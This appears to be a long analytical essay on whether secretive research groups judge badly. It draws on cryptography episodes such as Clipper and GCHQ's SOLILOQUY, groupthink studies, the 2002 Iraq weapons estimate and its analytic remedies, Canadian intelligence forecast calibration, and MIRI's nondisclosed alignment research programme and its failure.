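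Blaze was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and had learned about Clipper from the *New York Times*. The NSA lent him a card containing a later version of the chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. The packet's exact design was classified, but he could feed altered packets to the card and see which ones it accepted. Blaze (1994) reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the packet's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so someone who tried random packets would find one that the chip accepted after about that many attempts. The call would then have the full protection of Skipjack, but the police would recover a useless key.

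The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the system had met its basic design objective because it gave users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. Blaze doubts that a longer checksum would have saved Clipper. Almost as soon as the government announced the plan, critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government said it could read, and why companies would buy special chips when software was becoming fast enough. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with Clipper, and the government abandoned the idea by the end of the decade.

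Of the four episodes, this one gives the clearest sign that outside criticism would have helped. One researcher, Blaze, found the flaw without access to the classified design, and critics of the whole plan had identified its main weaknesses from the start. But Blaze's account suggests that the NSA was in a hurry, and haste can produce a bad design in any organisation. The flaw was in the system around Skipjack, so it is weak evidence of the NSA's skill at designing ciphers. Outsiders could not examine Skipjack itself until the NSA declassified it in 1998. The NSA was not hostile to criticism, since it lent Blaze the card and took his paper in good humour, but by then the government had already announced the system and AT&T was selling it.

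### SOLILOQUY

Large quantum computers would break both RSA and the Diffie–Hellman method, so cryptographers have been looking for replacements. In 2007 GCHQ secretly designed one called SOLILOQUY. Between 2010 and 2013 GCHQ researchers found a quantum attack on it. They presented the scheme and the attack together in October 2014, and The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive* (2014) reported that GCHQ had abandoned work on the scheme.

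SOLILOQUY uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The multiples of 6 form a simple lattice along a line, and either 6 or −6 generates all of them. SOLILOQUY's lattices belong to a more complex number system, called a cyclotomic ring, where each lattice has infinitely many generators and nearly all of them are huge. The private key is an unusually short generator, and the public key is the lattice it generates. To recover the private key, an attacker has to find a short generator from a description of the lattice.

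The attack first uses a quantum computer to find any generator, which is probably far too long. This generator equals the short one multiplied by a unit, a number whose inverse also belongs to the system, so the attacker then has to work out which unit it was. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithms of the units form a second lattice, so the problem becomes finding the point in that lattice closest to a known target. In most lattices this takes exponential time, which would make SOLILOQUY safe. But number theorists have long known a simple formula for units in cyclotomic rings, and it describes the second lattice well enough that the attacker can find the right point by rounding. Rounding works because the private key is short, which puts the target close to a lattice point.

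Open researchers had made the same mistake. In *Soliloquy*, an online discussion among cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein (2015) pointed out that an encryption scheme Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published in 2010 had no relevant differences from GCHQ's. Chris Peikert, another lattice specialist, replied that he, Bernstein and nearly every other expert had failed for years to see that a short generator made the lattice weak. Several of them had considered the central technique and given up on it. Bernstein had published a partial attack in February 2014, but it was much slower than GCHQ's. When he first saw GCHQ's slides, he dismissed the crucial step as silly.

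GCHQ's paper gave almost no details of that step, so other experts were sceptical too. Cramer, Ducas and colleagues (2016) questioned one of the GCHQ researchers and then proved, in *Recovering Short Generators of Principal Ideals in Cyclotomic Rings*, that the step works for a wide class of cyclotomic rings. Combined with other researchers' quantum algorithms, their proof also broke several published systems, including Smart and Vercauteren's. They then extended the method to lattices that have a single generator but not a short one. The points it finds there are fairly short, but not short enough to threaten most lattice-based encryption. In *Computing generator in cyclotomic integer rings*, Espitau, Fouque and colleagues worked out a faster way to do the first step on an ordinary computer and used it to attack Smart and Vercauteren's scheme. Mendelsohn and Nelson (2026) have since proposed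 a version of the design in a different number system, where nobody knows whether GCHQ's attack works.

Peikert argued that the error was avoidable. He estimated that at least 90% of the lattice papers at leading conferences over the previous decade included a proof that breaking the system would be at least as hard as solving the hardest cases of a well-studied lattice problem. SOLILOQUY had no such proof. Peikert worked almost exclusively on lattice-based systems and had an interest in defending the mainstream approach, but most open researchers had in fact adopted a rule that would have excluded SOLILOQUY. Neither GCHQ's designers nor Smart and Vercauteren had followed it.

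### Technical lead and judgement

These episodes give much better evidence that secret groups can lead in technique than that they have worse judgement. GCHQ was years ahead on public-key cryptography, IBM and the NSA were about 15 years ahead on differential cryptanalysis, and GCHQ was first to see why short generators are dangerous. The evidence about design is mixed, since DES was strong, Clipper was weak, and SOLILOQUY shared its flaw with published work. The evidence about how well secret groups judge importance comes mostly from GCHQ's failure to foresee what public-key cryptography would become.

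The feedback account of taste may explain this pattern. A codebreaker can test a cipher the week it is designed, and a successful attack leaves little doubt that the cipher is weak. Secret agencies employ their own codebreakers, so they can get this feedback without outsiders. But GCHQ could not have run an experiment in 1974 to find out how many people would want to shop over computer networks 25 years later. People with different customers might have guessed better, and GCHQ could not consult them without revealing the idea.

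Selective disclosure is the most serious problem with this comparison. Ellis promised to describe only techniques that were already public, so his history could not mention anything that only GCHQ had found. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, GCHQ began to publish six papers on the subject in December 1997, all written between 1970 and 1987. Agencies may also hide their failures, and SOLILOQUY is unusual because its designers published theirs. The public record therefore probably understates the secret side's technical lead, and outsiders cannot tell how often secret projects failed. Crypto-Gram noted that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had discovered public-key cryptography independently, as it sometimes claimed.

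The agencies were also large enough to have critics of their own. Ellis argued that cryptographers work in closed communities so that they have enough professional contact to ensure quality. Several groups at GCHQ studied his idea before Cocks solved it, and Cocks says that staff there shared half-finished ideas more readily than academics do. A nonprofit with a dozen researchers could be just as secretive but would have fewer colleagues to criticize its work. Williamson's many colleagues did not help him much, however, because his most useful critics would have been the specialists whose papers he could not follow.

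Foreign adversaries gave the British and American agencies a strong motive to test their own codes and plenty of foreign ciphers to practise on, but they rarely told the agencies which designs had failed. An adversary who broke a code kept quiet so as to keep reading the messages, whereas Blaze sent his paper to the NSA.

Finally, the two communities had different goals. GCHQ's job was to protect government communications, and it could regard public-key cryptography as a minor convenience without misunderstanding that job. IBM deliberately kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis because its team understood how valuable the technique was. A group that keeps its work secret because its purpose is narrow may understand that purpose well and still misjudge what its discoveries are worth to everyone else.

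Cocks later became GCHQ's chief mathematician and concluded that its staff did not have time to keep up with all the relevant outside research. He sponsored research posts at British universities and then set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on GCHQ projects and can continue their own careers in the other half.

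## Intelligence agencies, groupthink and its remedies

An intelligence analyst who judges what a foreign government is hiding may wait years to learn whether the judgement was right, whereas a codebreaker may learn within days whether an attack on a cipher works. Analysts also work from secret evidence and write mostly for readers inside government, so few outsiders can criticise their conclusions. After a serious failure, however, legislators sometimes read the files and interview the staff, and their inquiries give outsiders an unusually detailed view of how a closed group went wrong. These inquiries are better evidence about calibration than about research taste, because policymakers choose many of the questions that analysts answer.

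### Janis's theory

Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink from American decisions that had gone badly, comparing four failures with two successes (Esser, 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*). The failures were the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. The successes were the Marshall Plan to rebuild western Europe and President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Kennedy had also approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, with many of the same advisers, so their intelligence could hardly explain the different outcomes. In 1982 Janis added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example.

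According to *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998), Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a cohesive group with a leader who pushes a preferred answer, little contact with experts and no methodical way of weighing options. Stress makes it worse, especially if members have little hope of finding anything better than the leader's choice. Janis later added similarity of outlook as another condition.

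In these conditions, members start to want agreement more than a good answer. They feel that the group is moral and cannot fail, explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. Members with doubts keep quiet, and colleagues pressure anyone who speaks up. Self-appointed "mindguards" shield the group from unwelcome information. Each member hears no objections and concludes that everyone else agrees.

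The group then decides badly. The magazine The Psychologist lists the faults Janis had in mind. The group discusses only a few options, ignores new information about the risks of its first choice, and never reconsiders the options it rejected. It makes little use of experts and, because its members are sure that things will go well, makes no contingency plans.

### How much of the theory holds up

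Looking for these symptoms in known disasters is a weak test, since anyone who knows that an invasion failed will find ignored warnings. Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a stricter test in 1992. For each of ten decisions, they sorted a set of statements about the group by how well each one matched historians' accounts. They then compared the result with the patterns they would expect from groupthink and from careful deliberation.

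Tetlock's team agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases, and also found groupthink in the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany. But two rescue missions that Janis had suspected of groupthink, for the crew of the *Mayaguez* and for the American hostages in Iran, did not fit the pattern. The Iran mission still failed, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the discussion was bad. The historians also knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced how they described the meetings.

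Esser brought together the historical research and 11 laboratory studies, in which small groups solved problems such as which employees to lay off. The evidence for Janis's conditions is uneven:

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link or none | No overall effect on decision quality |
| Insulation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
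| Leader who pushes a preferred answer | Among the best predictors | Four studies in support, one mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Strong link when combined with other organisational faults | Three studies in support, one found no effect |
| Similar members | Among the best predictors | Not tested |
| Stress | Did not predict groupthink | Mixed results |

Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, but it has the weakest evidence of all his conditions. All the groups in his cases were cohesive, including the ones that decided well. In several experiments, members of cohesive groups were more willing to say what they thought. Cohesion may still do harm when it comes from members liking each other rather than from commitment to the task, particularly in large groups, but the evidence is only suggestive.

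Of the proposed causes of groupthink, directive leadership has the best support. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, although their members privately agreed with it less. Clark McCauley found the same gap between public and private opinion in two of the historical cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. In the other cases, members seem to have privately agreed with the group. A secret ballot might therefore help, but only if members have doubts they are hiding.

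The evidence on insulation is thinner and comes mainly from a few historical cases. In the only laboratory study, insulated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions than other groups, but consulted experts more often.

No study has confirmed the whole theory. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and noted that few experiments had produced the poor decisions groupthink is supposed to cause. They thought the theory became popular because it is intuitively appealing, and that people accepted it with some of the uncritical agreement Janis had warned about. In 2011, Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* found that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

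This research therefore supports critics of AI safety's shared houses and offices less than they might expect. It gives more reason to worry about a founder who announces which direction is right before anyone else has discussed it.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint judgement, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

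The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that most of the estimate's main judgements went beyond the evidence. The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and, to limit hindsight bias, tried to disregard what searchers had found since the war. Analysts knew that Iraq had run weapons programmes before 1991, had lied about them, and was buying "dual-use" equipment that could serve either weapons or ordinary industry. They did not know whether Iraq had kept its old weapons or what it wanted the equipment for, but the estimate presented their opinions as fact.

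The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, and called it groupthink. The presumption had understandable origins. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear progress before 1991 and failed to detect the September 11 plot in 2001, and they did not want to miss another threat.

Once analysts held the presumption, it affected how they read almost everything. When Iraq bought equipment through front companies, they took this as a sign that the equipment was for weapons, although Iraq bought legitimate goods the same way. They assumed that sources who denied the existence of weapons were lying or ignorant. When they found no clear evidence of weapons, they concluded that Iraq was hiding them well, so hardly any search result could count against the presumption.

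The presumption also determined what the agencies tried to find out. They told officers who handled human sources to find out where Iraq's banned weapons were and how many it was making, but never whether it had any. This is close to a failure of research taste, because the agencies put their effort into detailed questions and neglected the one on which the others depended.

Some conclusions rested on chains of earlier guesses, and the committee found that analysts had not carried the uncertainty forward from one step to the next. The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. That depended largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which in turn depended on the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck. For example, if each of three such steps had a 70% chance of being right when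 the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions but did not use them. Officials circulated a first draft on 23 September, held one day of discussion with analysts two days later, and had the final version approved and printed on 1 October. They did not send it to outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", since nobody held a different view.

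Analysts had in fact been arguing since spring 2001 about whether some aluminium tubes that Iraq wanted were for enriching uranium or for making artillery rockets. The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts. A CIA analyst explained that the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The director of central intelligence, who was supposed to represent every agency, told the committee that he had not known about the disagreement until the agencies drafted the estimate. The CIA also kept its doubts about two main sources on mobile biological laboratories from most analysts at other agencies. So there were some critics within the intelligence agencies, but they lacked either the information or the access to be effective.

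### Groupthink or weak evidence

The political scientist Paul 't Hart warned in 1991 that casually applying the word "groupthink" to bad decisions turns it into a convenient label that explains little. The Senate committee's use of the word is open to this objection. Janis wrote about small groups around a leader, whereas the estimate came from several large agencies, some of them rivals. The committee's general conclusions give many examples of analysts neglecting alternatives and reading evidence selectively, but few of people suppressing their doubts to fit in. Analysts who all remembered Iraq's earlier lies could have reached the same conclusion separately.

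Poor evidence explains part of the error. Until 1998 the agencies relied heavily on United Nations inspectors. When the inspectors left, the agencies had no human source in Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. They turned to satellite pictures, defectors and foreign intelligence services, and often could not question the original source. Better discussion would not have supplied the missing facts. The committee itself thought Iraq's past behaviour made it reasonable to suspect that the country had kept some weapons, so a careful group might also have leaned towards the wrong answer.

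But a careful group would have been much less sure. A shortage of evidence also can't explain the response when better evidence arrived. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had named, but analysts dismissed this finding as the work of inexperienced inspectors. When the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the evidence on the ground fully supported Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the agency.

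Political pressure is another possible cause. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) considered it alongside faulty collection and faulty analysis. The Senate committee found no evidence that such pressure had led analysts to exaggerate, but the White House refused to let the committee see the president's daily intelligence briefings on Iraq.

### Devil's advocates, red teams and competing hypotheses

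In devil's advocacy, a group appoints someone to make the best possible case against its favoured conclusion, whatever that person privately believes, and the group must then answer it. This guarantees that somebody objects. But colleagues know the advocate was assigned the role, so they may reply without seriously considering the argument.

A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan or conclusion, often by reasoning as an opponent would. For Iraq, a red team might have asked why a government that had destroyed its weapons would still fail to account for them. A red team's value depends on how much information it can see and how freely it can disagree. The CIA asked contractors to analyse the aluminium tubes, but they spent one day on the problem, received information only from the CIA and did not question any other agency. The committee regarded this as another symptom of groupthink.

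Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a more formal procedure that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and all the relevant evidence down the side. In each cell, the analyst rates how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst discards evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, because it cannot help choose between them. An analyst using ACH would probably have discarded Iraq's use of front companies at this stage. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the fewest points against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items and lists future events that would change it.

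Counting only the negative ratings is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite explanation, but it can give strange results. Suppose one explanation fits four pieces of evidence extremely well but conflicts strongly with a fifth, so it scores −2. A rival that neither fits nor conflicts with the first four and conflicts mildly with the fifth scores −1, so it ranks higher. ACH also leaves out how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in.

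In 2004 Congress required US agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, although there was very little research on whether they worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, 2019) later tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and used it on a test problem. The others used whatever method they liked.

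The problem was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. The Dengo were the largest tribe, with 45% of the population, and the Conda made up 30%. Given the evidence, and assuming the characteristics were independent of one another, the man was most likely a Conda (46%), and the next most likely tribe was the Dengo (31%).

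| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training made analysts think harder about which evidence was useful, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it after brief training. Mandel had already criticised ACH in print, although random assignment limits how far his views could have affected the result.

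The researchers also asked for the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other, a difference between groups that could be due to chance. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% removed about a third of the error. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Some of that gain came simply from averaging, which reduces the error of even random numbers. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not do for random numbers.

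Dhami and colleagues argue that if analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) doesn't help with a neat problem, it is unlikely to help with a messy one. That may be too pessimistic, because participants were given all four hypotheses in the neat problem, and nearly everyone in both groups wrote them down. The agencies failed over Iraq partly because they never seriously considered that it had no active weapons programmes. Even if ACH doesn't improve analysts' arithmetic, it could still be worth using if it gets them to write down a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed.

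Other experiments give little reason to think ACH cures bias. In a 2008 study of 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis among people with no experience of analysis, but not among those with experience, who had shown less of this bias to begin with. In another study that year, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups still favoured the hypothesis that the early evidence had supported, and the bias was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a checklist may not make up for a lack of disagreement.

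A simpler instruction has worked better in the laboratory. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues asked people to imagine how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had supported the opposite conclusion. This made them less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views.

### Well-calibrated forecasts from a secret unit

Inquiries usually follow failures, so they give a skewed picture of how well analysts perform. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) avoided this problem by scoring nearly all the clear forecasts that a team of 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each prediction a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the team later checked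 what had happened.

Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of even odds. The analysts were also well calibrated, and the errors they did make were mostly due to underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of this with a formula that moves a forecast f away from 50%:

t = f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The correction turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%. It reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose the exponent to fit these same forecasts, so it might not work as well on new ones. Another agency's forecasts might need the opposite correction.

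The Canadian analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best human forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts. But the two groups answered different questions, and the Canadians may have had easier ones. Mandel and Barnes note that the analysts were most underconfident about the harder questions, whereas people are usually overconfident about such questions. Their larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and some underconfidence. It did not support the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

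The first study left out forecasts that were hard to score. About 16% of the team's predictions used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to turn into numbers, and about 20% of the numerical ones had ambiguous outcomes. Treating the vague predictions as even odds worsened the team's overall score somewhat, but it was still good.

These results show that secrecy doesn't have to make a group overconfident, though this unit was far from isolated. A manager reviewed each forecast, and analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. They also had to defend their work to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability may explain the analysts' caution, and some groupthink experiments support them. When Kroon and colleagues told groups they would have to answer for a decision, members found it harder to agree but made better and less risky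 choices. The Canadian forecasts also date from the years just after the Iraq failure, when any Western agency had reason to be careful.

The analysts probably learned little from the scoring, because Mandel and Barnes calculated the scores afterwards and the analysts seem to have had no systematic feedback while they worked. Having to give a number may have helped by making them decide how sure they were, and it made it possible to check their judgments. In the United States, a 2018 study concluded that an internal prediction market, where staff bet on future events, was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Because the reports gave no numbers, five analysts had to read them and guess what probabilities the writers had meant. Mandel disputed the study's conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019).

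Quick outcomes may have helped analysts improve even without formal scores. Most of the Canadian forecasts covered a year or less, so analysts could learn from the news whether an election or a war had gone as they expected. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen. They may have learned from experience, or the weaker analysts may have left. In Tetlock's study, experience made no difference.

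Analysts had no such lessons about Iraq's weapons between 1998 and 2002. They could repeat the same judgement every year without events contradicting it, because only inspectors inside the country could have shown that the weapons were not there.

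## MIRI's nondisclosed research programme

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began a research agenda and kept the details private. It published its reasons in 2018, along with predictions about how the work would go, and at the end of 2020 announced that the programme had largely failed. Like the analysts who studied Iraq's weapons, MIRI's researchers could work for years before events proved them wrong. But they chose their own problems, so their case has more to do with research taste.

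### A replacement for gradient descent

The programme aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, gives the example of infinity. In 1700, even the best mathematicians got confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today can avoid this confusion because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts. MIRI believed that people were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and that this confusion would make powerful systems dangerous.

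MIRI had worked on such confusions for years with mathematics, most of it public, and continued to do so. The new directions also used software. They came from ideas by Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and researcher Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015.

MIRI has described the programme's themes but not its technical content. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, which developers use to train most modern AI systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers in whatever direction slightly reduces the system's errors. The resulting system may work well, but nobody designed its inner workings, and they are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as widely but produce systems people could understand and direct. It did not expect to match ordinary machine learning for speed or convenience, and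 Soares warned that its methods would not be able to sort pictures of cats any time soon.

MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that a computer could carry out transparently, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. It experimented with alignment problems it considered deeper than any that researchers had tested in software.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that gives every part of a program a type, such as "number" or "list of names", and rejects programs whose types don't fit together. Soares told applicants that they would always know where they stood, because code either passes the type checker or fails, and a proof either exists or is still missing. This feedback is fast, but it only shows that a piece of work is consistent, and the approach behind it can still fail.

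### The case for closure

Yudkowsky had already argued for secrecy in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he drafted in 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He wrote that a good AGI project needs "research closure", the ability to keep results from getting out by default. In November 2018 MIRI announced that its own research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that no prominent AI research group had done this before.

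Soares believed that researchers thought more freely in private, but he also had practical reasons for nondisclosure. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from them. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the papers were for. He compared the current work to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had distilled them. The policy would also let researchers share an idea with colleagues before working out whether it was safe to publish.

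MIRI worried about infohazards, true information whose spread could cause harm, and Soares explained the problem with two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which guards against rounding errors but never speeds up the calculation. If alignment insights are like that, he argued, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If alignment insights are like probability theory, publishing them could help people build dangerous systems sooner. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

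The same ideas could be useless to outsiders at the time and still too dangerous to release if they might become powerful later. But outsiders could not check either claim, and a group with nothing worth publishing could have made the same claims.

Soares also listed the drawbacks he expected. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, other groups could not build on its work, donors would have less information to base decisions on, and secrecy would bring social and administrative burdens. MIRI would also get less useful feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing other groups down. He thought MIRI would probably experience the other drawbacks in full, including the lost feedback.

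It is hard to say how much feedback MIRI gave up by not disclosing its research. Soares (2016) notes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's papers. But by Soares's account, most people in the field found MIRI's interests strange. The programme might have been largely ignored even without the nondisclosure policy, so MIRI may have lost less feedback than a group with many engaged critics would have.

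Some readers took an interest when Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). One was preparing a dissertation on a related subject and worried about unknowingly repeating MIRI's work. Another, Charlie Steiner, doubted the central idea. He argued that a system that recognises cats has to be complicated, and he was sceptical that any choice of method would avoid this complexity. MIRI may well have had an answer, but Steiner had only a few sentences to criticise, so neither side could learn much from the exchange.

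### Critics inside MIRI

With outsiders excluded, MIRI depended on its own staff to notice mistakes. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require "extremely close fit" on research taste when hiring, and that it had relaxed this somewhat but still wanted a fairly close fit. He told applicants that if MIRI's earlier theories didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either.

MIRI found most of its recruits through its own workshops, where computer scientists spent four and a half days discussing the risks of AI. Buck Shlegeris, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, describes selecting participants, teaching them, and conducting most of the technical interviews for engineers, while working on the nondisclosed research himself. Several new staff had worked at Google or OpenAI, and MIRI encouraged its mathematicians to form their own views, so the group had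 some diversity of background and opinion. But people chosen partly because they share the founders' taste are less likely to object if the founders pick the wrong problem.

There is some evidence that MIRI also limited discussion among its staff. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), two participants mention similar complaints from former employees. One describes staff building a component without knowing what it was for.

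This practice, called compartmentalization, limits information to named people or teams inside an organisation. It conflicts with Soares's argument that secrecy towards outsiders would let colleagues talk freely. But Taylor left in the programme's first year, others dispute much of her wider account of MIRI, and the remaining complaints are second-hand. It is therefore unclear how much the researchers could criticise each other's work in 2019.

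### From optimism to failure

In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some staff hoped the research might eventually lead to solutions to all the basic problems of alignment, and MIRI expected the secrecy policy to speed up its research significantly on balance. In its review of 2018, MIRI described its progress as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software.

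By December 2019 Soares was less satisfied. MIRI (2019) quoted him as saying that he felt less confused every week but was disappointed by how long this preparatory work was taking. He still expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later, MIRI (2020) published his statement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some moved to other projects, and some stayed to see whether they could rescue the work.

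The predictions were too optimistic, but they are poor evidence about MIRI's calibration. Soares gave no probabilities and did not define "soon". His 2018 and 2019 forecasts concerned the same project, so they amount to little more than one mistake. The predicted speed-up is untestable because nobody knows how fast the research would have gone in the open.

The forecasts show how little evidence Soares had. His example of progress in 2019 was noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things rank or contain one another, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Such moments may mark real progress, but a researcher could have many of them while pursuing an approach that doesn't work.

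MIRI published spending forecasts that were too low three years in a row. It predicted about $2.8 million for 2018 and spent just over $3.75 million. For 2019 it predicted $4.4 million to $5.5 million and spent around $6 million. For 2020 it predicted $6.4 million to $7.4 million and, by December, expected to finish slightly above the top of that range. Some of the misses had good reasons, such as unexpected donations and the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic, and budgeting has little to do with research taste. But outsiders can see the pattern because MIRI published figures for its spending, which it did not do for its closed research.

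MIRI had tried something similar for its published mathematics. Scott Garrabrant, who led that work, predicted how much progress MIRI's publications would represent in 2018 and then scored the result. A score of 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area of published research | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world it is part of | 3 | 1 |
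| How an agent can safely delegate to another | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Progress fell short of the prediction in three areas and exceeded it in none. But Garrabrant scored only published work, and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than he had expected, so the scores don't show that the research itself went worse than he predicted. MIRI then stopped making these forecasts because it could not predict what it would disclose in 2019. The secrecy policy had deprived MIRI of a check on its own calibration, a drawback Soares had not listed.

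MIRI's money came mainly from one funder. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. This money supported all of MIRI's work, and MIRI did not say how much went to the closed programme, which had been its largest focus for several years. Soares had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, but Open Philanthropy gave about three times as much in 2020 as in 2018. MIRI never came under pressure from falling donations, which might have forced it to reconsider sooner.

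### What the failure says about MIRI's taste

One failed project says very little about the taste of the people who chose it, because most projects this ambitious fail anyway. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such agendas fail 85% of the time when people with good taste choose them and 97% of the time when people with bad taste do. A failure then multiplies the odds of bad taste by

0.97 / 0.85 ≈ 1.14.

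Suppose the programme had a 15% chance of success if the group had good research taste and a 3% chance if it had poor taste. Someone who thought poor taste was 50% likely should then raise that to about 53% after the programme failed. A success would have been much stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely under good taste.

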